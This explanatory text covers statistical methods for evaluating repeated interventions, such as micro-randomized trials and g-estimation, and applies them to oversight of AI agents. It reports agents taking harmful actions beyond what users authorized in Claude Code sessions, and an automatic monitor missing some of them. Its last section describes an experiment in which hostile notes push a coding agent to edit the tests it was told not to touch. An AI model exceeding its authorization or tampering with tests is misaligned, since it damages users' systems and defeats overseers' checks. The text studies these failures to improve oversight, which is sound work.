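Estimates can also be unreliable when combinations that the new rule would often produce are rare in the records. Li and colleagues measure this mismatch by squaring how often the new rule would produce each combination, dividing by how often it appears in the records, and adding up the results. The sum is 1 for a perfect match, and their upper bound on the mean squared error is proportional to the sum divided by the number of runs. If the new rule would produce a combination 10% of the time but it makes up only 0.1% of the records, that combination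 alone adds 0.1² / 0.001 = 10 to the sum. Reaching the same error bound then takes more than ten times as many runs as it would with a perfect match.

Their remedy is to spend a limited budget of new test runs on the gaps. This improved estimates in two simulated environments and in a study based on real driving logs. They have not shown that it works for language-model agents, and their method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future.

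The other limit is the number of decisions. If a run involves 20 decisions, each made by coin flip, about one run in a million follows a given sequence, and that run gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about 1,050,000. In 10,000 records, there is about a 1% chance of finding such a run, so the estimated success rate is almost always zero. If the records contain one matching run and it succeeded, the estimate is about 10,500%. These estimates would average out to the right answer over many data sets, but that doesn't help someone who has only one data set.

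*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon". Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents impossible percentages, but *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of runs needed can still grow as 2 to the power of the number of decisions. Another variant weights each reward only by the decisions made before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance. This variant can't help when the only outcome comes at the end of the run, as in most agent benchmarks.

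Records of past oversight are much more informative about intervention rules similar to the one that produced them. If the overseer intervened at random at 5% of decision points, about 36% of 20-decision runs contain no intervention, so the records can be used to estimate what never intervening would achieve. But they are useless for evaluating an overseer who always intervenes, because almost no run would contain 20 interventions.

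Some researchers avoid multiplying weights across many decisions by evaluating one decision at a time. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs from a pilot of a language-model health coach to compare ways of choosing a tool and a conversational style for each turn. It caps the weights at 50, which limits the influence of any one turn but adds some bias. Evaluating turns separately can miss delayed effects, so the results aren't presented as unbiased estimates of the value of whole conversations.

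The *doubly robust* estimators introduced above can still be accurate if either the probabilities or the predictions are wrong, but not both. This helps when an analyst has to guess how a human overseer made decisions. Their estimates also usually vary less than those from plain weighting, because the weights apply only to the prediction errors. If a run with a weight of 20 succeeds and the model predicted an 85% chance of success, the weight multiplies the error of 0.15 instead of the full outcome of 1. But these estimators can't correct for unrecorded reasons behind the overseer's decisions, and for choices that nobody tried, they rely entirely on the model's predictions.

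### A comparison from Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run under two kinds of oversight. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model checks actions instead and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in the two modes from May and June 2026. A session is one continuous exchange with the agent and may include several tasks.

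The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level tested.

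The serious harm figures of 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. The difference between them doesn't show that automatic checks prevent 62% of serious harm. For example, two equally safe modes could each have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63, all of them flagged. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates.

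Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was optional in those months. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. If users were already doing this, more of the manual sessions involved work that could cause serious damage, which would be confounding by indication. Suppose that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions with access to a live system and 0.5% of those without it. If 61% of the manual sessions and 20% of the auto mode sessions had such access, the rates of serious harm would again be 6.3% and 2.4%.

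Experience may matter too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that sessions by novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. If skilled users were also more likely to choose auto mode, their sessions might have gone better under either kind of oversight. But experts also had the agent take more than twice as many actions per instruction as novices did, which gives it more chances to cause damage.

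The agents themselves may have differed between auto mode and manual mode. At launch, auto mode worked only with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 still excludes older models such as Sonnet 4.5, which people could use in manual mode.

Users can also switch modes partway through a session, and auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in total. A session that went badly under automatic checks could therefore end as a manual one. Counting such sessions as manual would move some of auto mode's worst results into the manual group. This is the time-varying problem again, because the trouble that prompted the switch arose under the earlier oversight.

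The comparison is still some evidence that automatic checks don't lead to much more harm than the approvals they replaced, because if they did, these biases would have to be even larger to explain the result. A separate controlled test with paid testers, who did not choose their own form of oversight, also favoured the automatic check.

But neither result shows that automatic checks are better than careful human review. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking them, so "manual" sessions often included actions that nobody reviewed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. It also says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. All 52 actions came from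 sessions where someone had noticed the problem.

Anthropic's change of default made a better comparison possible. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on some plans but stayed optional for Enterprise customers. Users didn't choose that date. If serious harm then decreased more on the plans that changed than among Enterprise customers, differences between the people who prefer each mode would be a less likely explanation. The analysis would need to include sessions that the pipeline didn't flag, and to group accounts by plan instead of by the mode each session ended in.

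## How do micro-randomized trials measure repeated interventions?

In a *micro-randomized trial*, researchers randomize whether to intervene at every decision point. This prevents an overseer's unrecorded reasons for intervening from distorting the comparison, as they can in records of past oversight. Each participant often goes through hundreds of decision points, getting the intervention at some and not at others. Researchers can use these data to estimate how much the intervention helps, in which situations, and whether its effect fades. They developed the design for phone apps and have recently begun to use it on AI agents.

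### The design of the HeartSteps trial

Klasnja and colleagues introduced the design using HeartSteps, the walking app, as their example. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the trial eventually ran, which differed from the original plan in several details.

The researchers first considered a decision point for every minute of the waking day. They chose five times a day because earlier data showed that employed people's step counts varied most at those times. Each participant set the exact hours. Other apps need different spacing. For example, an app for people recovering from alcohol dependence might check every two minutes whether someone is close to a liquor store (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015, *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*).

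A participant is *available* at a decision point if an intervention would be safe and sensible. HeartSteps sent nothing if the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving, walking or had just stopped walking. Participants could also switch the suggestions off for up to eight hours. The trial randomizes participants only at decision points when they are available, so its results apply only to those points.

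The randomization probability has to balance precision against the burden on participants. A 50% chance of intervening gives the most precise estimates, but the HeartSteps team planned on 40%, or two suggestions a day, to avoid annoying people. In pilot tests, participants missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket. The team therefore raised the probability to 60%, split equally between suggestions to take a short walk and "anti-sedentary" suggestions to get up and move for a minute or two.

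The proximal outcome was the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point, instead of the 60 minutes originally planned. Five or fifteen minutes would have given people too little time to act, while an hour would have included enough unrelated walking that it could hide the effect of a brief stretch. Qian and colleagues warn that extra steps in that half hour may not increase long-term activity, since someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less for the rest of the day.

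### How it differs from other randomized trials

A standard trial randomizes each participant once, to get the app or not. This shows whether the app works overall, but not when to send a suggestion. Among the people who had the app, the original randomization doesn't make moments with a suggestion comparable to moments without one.

Some questions call for randomizing whole participants. BariFit, an app for people who have had weight-loss surgery, used both methods in a 120-day trial. The researchers randomized walking suggestions five times a day, but assigned each person only once, at the start, to either a step goal every day or a step goal with occasional rest days. They wanted to know which strategy led to more walking over four months, so each person had to follow the same one throughout.

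A SMART, the multi-stage trial described earlier, can compare whole treatment regimes on the final outcome because it has only a few stages. A micro-randomized trial has too many decision points for that, so it estimates only the average effect of one decision. Researchers use these estimates to write an intervention rule, which they can then test as a whole in a standard trial.

### The causal excursion effect

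The main quantity that these trials estimate is the *causal excursion effect*. Let Yₜ₊₁ be the proximal outcome after decision point t, and let Iₜ equal 1 if the participant is available. Āₜ₋₁ stands for all the interventions that the trial has randomly assigned so far, and Sₜ for the facts from the history that interest the researchers, such as the person's location. The effect is

E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ].

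The causal excursion effect compares two short departures, or excursions, from the trial's randomization. In both, the participant goes through the trial as usual up to decision point t, then always gets the intervention in one and never gets it in the other. If Sₜ, the set of moderators being studied, is empty, the effect is an average over all situations in which people were available. A blip effect is instead specific to a full history.

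Because earlier interventions are part of the average, the effect depends on how often the trial intervened. Suppose a suggestion adds 60 steps if the app sent nothing at the previous decision point, but only 20 if it did (these numbers are invented). If the app sends suggestions with probability p and people are always available, the excursion effect is

60(1 − p) + 20p = 60 − 40p.

For the same suggestion and the same people, the effect is 36 steps at the 60% randomization probability used in HeartSteps and 48 steps at the 30% used in BariFit. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2016) therefore recommends reporting the randomization probabilities with the effect.

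A positive excursion effect doesn't mean that the app should always intervene. In the example, sending suggestions with probability p adds an average of p(60 − 40p) steps per decision point. That is 21.6 steps at 60%, but only 20 if the app sends a suggestion every time. The average is highest at 75%. The 36-step effect overstates the benefit because it leaves out how a suggestion makes the next one less effective. Boruvka and colleagues define *lagged effects* to measure such consequences. At 60%, a suggestion now lowers the expected steps after the next decision point by 0.6 × 40 = 24, which leaves a net gain of 12. This supports sending suggestions somewhat more often than in the trial, but not at every opportunity.

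### Weighted and centered least squares

Boruvka and colleagues also developed the standard method for estimating these effects. It chooses the functions g and β that minimize

Σ IₜWₜ[Yₜ₊₁ − g(Hₜ) − (Aₜ − p̃ₜ)β(Sₜ)]²,

where the sum is over all participants and decision points. Here g(Hₜ) is a rough prediction of the outcome from the history, and β(Sₜ) is the excursion effect. The analyst chooses p̃ₜ, a reference probability that may depend only on Sₜ. If pₜ is the probability of intervening that the trial actually used, the weight Wₜ is p̃ₜ/pₜ when the app intervened and (1 − p̃ₜ)/(1 − pₜ) when it didn't.

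The weights matter when the trial's probability depends on the situation. Suppose an app sends suggestions with probability 0.5 when people are at home and 0.1 when they are elsewhere, and that the results are as follows:

| Location | Decision points with a suggestion | Average steps with a suggestion | Average steps without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 500 of 1,000 | 260 | 200 |
| Elsewhere | 100 of 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

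A suggestion adds 60 steps at home and none elsewhere, so the average effect is 30 steps. Comparing all decision points with and without a suggestion gives an estimate of only 2 steps, because the app sent most suggestions at home, where people walk less. An ordinary regression that controls for location but assumes the same effect in both places gives 44 steps. This estimate is closer to the effect at home because decision points there were split evenly between those with and without a suggestion, which allows a more precise comparison.

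With a reference probability of 0.3, each suggestion sent at home counts as 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 of a decision point, and each one sent elsewhere counts as 0.3/0.1 = 3 decision points. The weighted data look as if the app had sent suggestions 30% of the time in both places. The weighted averages are 280 steps with a suggestion and 250 without, which gives the correct difference of 30.

*Centering* means subtracting p̃ₜ from Aₜ, which codes a suggestion as 0.7 and no suggestion as −0.3. In the weighted data, these values average to zero in both places, so they are unrelated to anything in the history, and a mistake in g(Hₜ) can't bias the estimated effect.

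For example, suppose the analyst estimates separate effects for suggestions sent at home and elsewhere, but leaves location out of g(Hₜ) even though people walk more when they are away from home. Without centering, the weighted regression compares the suggestions in both places with the same baseline of 250 steps. It estimates an effect of 10 steps at home and 50 elsewhere, which would lead the designers to send suggestions in the wrong place. With centering, it gives the correct effects of 60 and 0. Centering is valuable because the history in such a trial is usually too long to model correctly.

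Boruvka and colleagues tested the weighted and centered method on 1,000 simulated trials, each with 30 people and 30 decision points. The true effect averaged −0.20 but varied strongly with a changing feature of the situation, which also influenced the probability of treatment. An ordinary regression that controlled for this feature gave an average estimate of −0.10, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. The weighted and centered method gave an average estimate of −0.20, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

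In the simulations, the ordinary regression's coverage fell to 57% when the model assumed that a person's outcomes are correlated over time. Analysts often add this assumption to make the regression more precise. Liao and colleagues explain that such a model combines later outcomes with earlier treatments that may have influenced them. The weighted and centered method leaves the correlation out of the effect estimate and allows for it only in the standard errors.

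If the trial uses the same probability at every available decision point, as HeartSteps did, the weights can all be set to 1. The method is then an ordinary regression with a centered treatment variable. The analyst must still avoid adjusting for anything that the current intervention could have changed. Klasnja and colleagues use the example of an evening prompt to plan the next day's exercise. The analysis can adjust for how burdened people felt before the prompt, but not for how they felt the day after, since the prompt may have been a burden.

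### What the trial found

The first HeartSteps trial followed 44 adults for six weeks. On average, participants took 253 steps in the 30 minutes after a decision point without a suggestion. Sending a suggestion changed that as follows:

| Suggestion | Average effect over six weeks | Effect at the start of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | +35 steps (14%, p = 0.06) | +167 steps (66%, p < 0.01) |
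| Walking | +59 steps (24%, p = 0.02) | +271 steps (107%, p < 0.01) |
| Anti-sedentary | None detectable | |

The walking suggestions clearly worked at first, but their effect shrank over the six weeks. The combined effect started at 167 steps and averaged 35. If it had declined in a straight line, it would have reached zero near the end of the fourth week, though the real decline may have had a different shape. In another six-week trial, daily motivational text messages initially added 729 steps a day for 93 students, and that effect also decreased over time.

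People may have begun to ignore the suggestions, but Liao and colleagues point out that the group of available participants can also change. Someone who has developed a habit of walking after lunch is no longer available at that time, and neither is someone who keeps switching the suggestions off out of annoyance. The effect in week six may therefore apply to different people from the effect in week one. Researchers can investigate this by analysing availability as a separate outcome.

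These figures measure the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not the person saw it. Qian and colleagues expected participants to see about two-thirds of suggestions. If the unseen ones had no effect, each suggestion that someone saw added about 35 × 3/2 = 53 steps on average.

### How many people and how many decision points?

Testing each of the 210 decision points separately would require a very large trial. Liao and colleagues instead assume that the effect changes smoothly over time, for instance by rising and then falling along a curve with three parameters, and calculate how many people are needed to detect it. Klasnja and colleagues used this method to work out how many people HeartSteps would need for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. They found that 43 would be enough if participants were available half the time, or 33 if they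 were available 70% of the time.

Only available decision points provide information, and the amount is roughly proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability of intervening. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 only lowers this product from 0.25 to 0.24. At ρ = 0.05 the product is 0.0475, so a trial that intervenes this rarely needs about five times as many decision points as one with ρ = 0.5.

More decision points per person can't fully replace more people, because the effect may differ from person to person. In a simple model, the variance of the estimated average effect is

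v/n + σ²/(n·m·ρ(1 − ρ)),

where n is the number of people, m the number of available decision points for each, σ² the random variation in outcomes, and v the variation in the effect between people. More decision points shrink only the second term.

Suppose 40 people have 100 available decision points each, with σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and effects whose standard deviation between people is 0.3. The standard error is then 0.057. Ten times as many decision points per person would reduce it only to 0.048, whereas ten times as many people would reduce it to 0.018. If the effect were the same for everyone, both changes would help equally. Similarly, a long trial with few people can show how an effect varies with the time of day, but not with age.

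### Several treatments and yes-or-no outcomes

The original method compares one intervention with none and works best for outcomes such as step counts. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (Lin and Qian, 2025) extends it to several kinds of intervention. The extended method uses a separate centered variable for each kind and estimates each kind's effect relative to no intervention, so researchers can also test whether one kind works better than another. The paper includes a formula for the number of participants needed.

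*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four ways to review it, with or without feedback from a language model, and with questions about either the whole session or individual replies. Students rated feedback combined with questions about individual replies 1.29 points higher on a seven-point scale than the most basic review (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). However, they asked fewer good questions in the session after this combined review, according to an automatic classifier.

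That trial had a median of only seven randomizations per student, and the students gave ratings after 91 of 171 sessions. If they were more likely to rate a review they had liked, the comparison could be biased despite the randomization. A software fault also hid the questions about the whole session in some cases, and the researchers treated those sessions as unavailable. Since the fault affected only two of the four kinds of review, availability depended on the result of the randomization, when it should always be determined beforehand.

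For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually measure the effect as a ratio of probabilities, on a logarithmic scale:

log(E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ] / E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ]).

If a reminder raises the chance that someone records their meals from 40% to 50%, the ratio is 1.25 and its logarithm is 0.22. An increase from 4% to 5% gives the same value, so researchers should also report the underlying percentages. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) applies this measure to BariFit's morning reminders to record food. It found no detectable effect overall, and no detectable variation in the effect by gender, day of the study or whether the person had completed the previous day's record.

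*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) combines the two extensions. Its method also covers outcomes measured over a period that includes later decision points. For these outcomes, it compares intervening only once during the period, at the first decision point, with not intervening at all. Records that fit these patterns can be rare, which leads to the same large weights as in off-policy evaluation.

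The options a trial compares determine what it can show. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, the protocol for a new trial, describes sending one of three differently worded reminders at every scheduled mealtime. The outcome is whether the person records a meal within two hours. The trial can show which wording works best and whether people get used to it, but not whether any reminder is better than none.

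### Effects on the final outcome

Until recently, researchers had no practical way to use these trials to estimate the effect of one decision on the distal outcome. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, proposes comparing

E[Y(D, Aₜ = Iₜ)] − E[Y(D, Aₜ = 0)],

where Y is the outcome at the end of the study and D is the trial's own randomization at every other decision point. Setting Aₜ = Iₜ means intervening if the person is available. This is a blip effect averaged over histories, with the trial's randomization as the rule for all later decisions.

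Keeping that randomization avoids the enormous weights that arise when an analyst evaluates a completely new rule. Only the decision at time t differs from the trial's procedure, so each record needs a weight for that one decision, such as 1/0.6 or 1/0.4, instead of a product of 210 weights. But the result only describes the effect of changing one decision, so it can't show how well a new rule would work if the app followed it throughout.

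The distal effect includes consequences that the proximal effect excludes. If a suggestion gets someone to walk but also annoys them into switching the app off, the proximal effect includes only the walk, while the distal effect also includes the lost benefit of later suggestions.

Qian applied the method to 37 HeartSteps participants, who were available at about 80% of decision points. The analysis estimated how suggestions during the first five weeks affected participants' average daily step count in week six. On average, a decision to send a suggestion raised that count by an estimated 69 steps (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). When Qian let the effect change steadily over time, the estimate was 344 steps at the first decision point (−74 to 761) and fell by 3.4 with each later one (−7.5 to 0.7). With a more flexible curve, the estimated effect rose during the first week and then fell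 to zero around the end of the second.

Qian proposes that early suggestions help people form a habit, while later ones reach people who already have the habit or have stopped paying attention. That is plausible, but the intervals for the average effect, the initial effect and the decline all include zero. The estimates are also too large to take literally. The first five weeks had 175 decision points, each with a 60% chance of a suggestion when the person was available. If each suggestion added 69 steps and the effects added up, the suggestions would account for 175 × 0.6 × 69, or about 7,200 steps a day in week six. Klasnja and colleagues equate the full recommended level of activity with roughly 10,000 steps a day.

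## What have randomized interventions on AI agents shown?

In November 2026, Sawarni and colleagues adapted the micro-randomized trial to AI agents. They found that a review raised the success rate for some kinds of tool call and made no detectable difference for others, so an average over all calls can obscure which calls are worth reviewing. They also estimated the value of a review under different assumptions about later reviews, and checked some estimates by running the agents again.

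### A coin flip at every tool call

In the retail experiment, the software pauses whenever the agent proposes a tool call. It records the proposal and the history, then flips a fair coin to decide whether the call goes to the reviewer or runs directly. The run then continues, and the software flips again at the agent's next proposal.

Because a coin flip decides every review, sequential exchangeability and positivity hold by design.

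The analysis uses only the recorded history, the coin flips and the final outcome, so it also works for a model that outsiders can use but not inspect. It doesn't assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future.

Sawarni and colleagues ran the same design on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Agents | The coin flip decides between | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | Serve an online shop's customers | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Review and direct execution | 2,280 per agent |
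| ToolSandbox | Operate a simulated phone | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Review and direct execution | 3,096 per agent |
| ImpossibleBench | Solve coding problems, some with contradictory tests | Qwen3.5 Flash | A hostile and a neutral note | 1,218 |

In the first two experiments, the reviewer was GPT-6 Luna at high reasoning effort. The agents worked at minimal or low effort, so the reviewer had plenty to correct.

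### Three ways to value a review

If π is the rule for all later decision points, the blip effect of a review at history h is

b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h],

where Yₜ(1; π) is the final outcome if the overseer intervenes now and follows π afterwards. Sawarni and colleagues estimate this effect under two rules. One keeps flipping the coin for later reviews, as the experiment did, and the other makes no later reviews. They also estimate the *policy gain*, which is how much better a whole intervention rule does than never intervening.

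The earlier example with two checkpoints shows how far apart these values can be. All figures are net of the cost of reviews:

| Question | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What does a plan review add if a coin flip decides the second review? | 0.705 − 0.66 | 0.045 |
| What does it add if there is no second review? | 0.71 − 0.62 | 0.09 |
| What does the best rule add, compared with never reviewing? | 0.78 − 0.62 | 0.16 |

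Reviewing only the plan gains 0.09, and reviewing only the runs that are off course halfway through gains 0.14. Doing both gains 0.16, which is again less than the sum of the separate gains, 0.23.

As in the phone-app trials, an intervention's average effect also depends on how often earlier interventions took place. In the coin-flip data, 30% of runs are off course at the halfway point, so a second review adds 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.035 on average. If the overseer reviewed every plan, only 20% of runs would be off course, and the average effect of a second review would be −0.01.

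In the retail experiment, the blip effects are averages per decision point, while the policy gain is an average per run. Suppose reviewing a cancellation raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, but the agent proposes a cancellation in only one run out of ten, and never more than once per run. Reviewing every cancellation then raises the overall success rate by about 2 percentage points.

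### Estimating the effect when later reviews stay random

For the effect with later reviews decided by coin flip, Sawarni and colleagues use *augmented inverse probability weighting* (AIPW). It is a doubly robust method, like Sakaguchi's, and has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the final outcome from the history, once with a review at the current decision point and once without. Call the predictions m(H, 1) and m(H, 0).
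2. Calculate a score for each decision point, which is the predicted effect plus a correction for the prediction error.
3. Average the scores over all decision points of the same kind, such as every proposed cancellation.

With a fair coin, the score for a reviewed call is

m(H, 1) − m(H, 0) + 2[Y − m(H, 1)],

and for a call that ran directly it is

m(H, 1) − m(H, 0) − 2[Y − m(H, 0)].

The factor 2 is 1 divided by the probability of one half.

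Suppose the model predicts that a group of calls will lead to success 70% of the time with a review and 60% without, when the true rates are 80% and 60%. The scores are:

| | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.10 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.10 − 2 × 0.70 = −1.30 |
| Not reviewed | 0.10 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.70 | 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.30 |

Reviewed calls average 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.2 × 1.30 = 0.30, and the others average −0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1.30 = 0.10. The overall average is 0.20, which is the true effect, even though the model predicted 0.10. Because the experimenters know the probability of a review, bad predictions don't bias the estimate, though they do make it less precise.

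This holds only if the model wasn't trained on the outcome it is correcting. The researchers therefore divide the runs into five parts and make predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four, a procedure called *cross-fitting*. All the decision points from one run stay in the same part.

The confidence intervals account for decision points in the same run sharing a final outcome. However, they treat runs as independent, even though the 2,280 retail runs came from 228 tasks repeated ten times each, and half of those tasks were variants of the other half. The intervals may therefore be too narrow for new tasks, for the same reason that more decision points per person can't fully replace more people in a phone-app trial.

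### Removing later reviews from the outcome

Estimating the effect of a review when no later reviews follow is harder, because few runs in the data have no later reviews. A run with ten proposed calls has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues instead use g-estimation to fit a *structural nested mean model*, a formula for how the blip effect depends on the history.

In the retail experiment, the formula has 24 inputs. Sixteen record which tools the agent proposes to use. Others include whether an earlier call returned an error, whether an earlier review changed a proposal, and whether the agent is about to change the records after the customer has confirmed. The blip effect is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The coefficients differ between four phases of the run: before the agent identifies the customer, before it reads an order or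 the catalogue, before it changes any records, and after it changes them.

The method subtracts from each run's outcome whatever the later reviews contributed:

corrected outcome = Y − Σ (Aⱼ − π(Hⱼ)) b(Hⱼ; π),

where the sum is over all later decision points j. If π makes no later reviews, π(Hⱼ) is 0 and the formula subtracts the effect of every later review that took place.

In the example with two checkpoints, this means subtracting −0.10 from the outcome of each on-course run that got a second review and 0.35 from the outcome of each off-course run that got one. Runs with a plan review then average 0.71 instead of 0.705, and runs without one average 0.62 instead of 0.66. The difference, 0.09, is the value of a plan review with no second review, even though half of these runs did get a second review.

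G-estimation estimates the blip effects by finding the coefficients for which the corrected outcome, after also subtracting the effect of the current review, no longer depends on the current coin flip. The retail analysis starts with the last phase and works backwards. A-learning uses the same kind of subtraction but assumes that later decisions follow the best rule, while here the analyst chooses the rule.

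The value of a whole rule follows from a similar correction at every decision point in the run:

E[Y(π)] = E[Y + Σ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) b(Hₜ; π)].

This adds the blip effect where the rule would have intervened and the coin flip did not, and subtracts it in the opposite case. The coin-flip runs in the example average 0.6825. To find the value of never reviewing, we subtract 0.0175 for the second reviews and 0.045 for the plan reviews, which leaves 0.62. For the best rule, we add 0.0875 at the halfway point and 0.01 at the plan, which gives 0.78. Each rule needs its own fitted model because the blip effects depend on what happens later. All the models can use the same runs.

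Unlike AIPW, this method can give wrong answers when its formula for the blip effect is wrong, even though the reviews were assigned at random. For example, if reviews of cancellations help mainly when the customer has several open orders, the formula can only give an average over customers, because the 24 inputs don't include the number of orders.

The two methods gave almost identical estimates of the effect when later reviews are randomized, which weakly supports the formula. Sawarni and colleagues point out that a formula that works for this effect may still be wrong when the rule for later reviews changes.

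### Which retail calls were worth reviewing?

When later reviews were randomized, reviewing GPT-5 nano's tool calls made it more likely to complete the customer's request, whether it was about to read records or change them. Among individual tools, the results were clearest for cancelling orders and changing the items in an order, where the 95% confidence intervals were above zero. The interval for changing a payment method included zero, so it's unclear from these data whether reviewing those calls helps.

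Among the calls that only read records, reviews helped when the agent was identifying the customer or retrieving an order's details, but had no clear effect when it was reading the product catalogue. An overseer who reviewed only irreversible actions would miss this benefit. Looking up the wrong customer doesn't change the shop's database, but it can make the agent's later steps wrong.

For Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, the average effect over all read calls was close to zero, but the effect for reading account details was positive, with an interval above zero. This may be a real exception that the average hides, or it may be chance, since the researchers looked at every tool and several groupings of tools.

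They then tested the structural nested mean models directly. For GPT-5 nano, they chose nine rules, each of which reviews every call of one kind and no other calls. They ran each rule 456 times and compared the measured gains with those the models had estimated from the coin-flip data. The measured and estimated gains were positive for all nine rules. Their intervals overlapped in every case, and for eight rules the measured gain fell within the model's interval.

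This is the best evidence that the method works on agents, because the directly measured gains don't depend on the formula for the blip effect. It would still miss moderate errors, because if the agent succeeds about half the time, the difference between two independent sets of 456 runs has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. All nine gains are also measured against the same never-review baseline, so they aren't independent.

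The models have the advantage of reusing data. Testing the nine rules directly took 4,104 runs, not counting those for never reviewing, and a tenth rule would need another 456. The models can provide an estimate for a tenth rule from the original 2,280 runs alone, provided the formula is adequate for that rule.

These gains don't account for the cost of the reviews, each of which required GPT-6 Luna to read the policy and the conversation. An overseer with access to such a model could instead give it the whole task, but the experiment doesn't test this option.

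### Ranking actions by the benefit of review

Sawarni and colleagues suggest publishing such estimates as a leaderboard of "decision impact scores", which would rank an agent's actions by how much a review changes the expected outcome. The scores would measure the benefit of review, whereas a failure critic estimates the risk of failure.

ToolSandbox shows what the ranking could look like. In this benchmark, an agent uses up to 33 tools to send messages, set reminders, change settings and look things up on a simulated phone. The benchmark gives partial credit, but a run scores zero if it meets any failure condition. The researchers estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of tool calls, from broad capabilities down to single tools.

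For GPT-5 nano, reviewing a tool call related to time and calculations raised the score by an average of 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing a call to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised it by an average of 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). An overseer who looked only at the group's average might stop reviewing any calls in the group and lose the benefit for timestamps.

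But the timestamp result could easily be a chance finding from searching many groups. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true effect, so if reviews had no effect in any group, we would still expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. The timestamp interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, while a strict correction for 49 comparisons would require about 0.001. The largest estimates in such a ranking also tend to be too high, because luck helps put them at the top. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat the result as a candidate for testing in a separate trial that names its target in advance.

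Rare actions are even harder to rank. GPT-5 nano seldom converted seconds into hours and minutes, and the interval for the effect of reviewing those calls ran from substantial harm to substantial benefit. Claude Haiku 5.5 never used that tool, so the tool would not appear in its ranking. Rankings will also differ between agents. An experimenter who cares about a rare action, such as deleting a contact, would need more tasks that call for it.

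Part of the benefit in ToolSandbox may come from the reviewer having information the agent lacked. Some versions of the tasks scrambled the tools' names or documentation. The agent saw only the scrambled version, while the reviewer also received the relevant rules for using the tools, so the estimates don't separate the effect of a second opinion from the effect of better information. The researchers also chose the form of the structural nested mean model for ToolSandbox after looking at how sparse the data were, and the intervals don't account for that choice.

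### When a hostile message does the most damage

In the third experiment, the intervention was meant to do harm. Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at each coding problem and was told not to edit the tests. In half the runs, the tests contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass them all. The agent could report this and stop. After each of the first five failed submissions, a coin flip decided whether the agent received a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rule. The outcome was whether the benchmark detected a violation by the end of the run.

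| Situation when the note arrived | Increase in violations, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 (0.6 to 6.1) |
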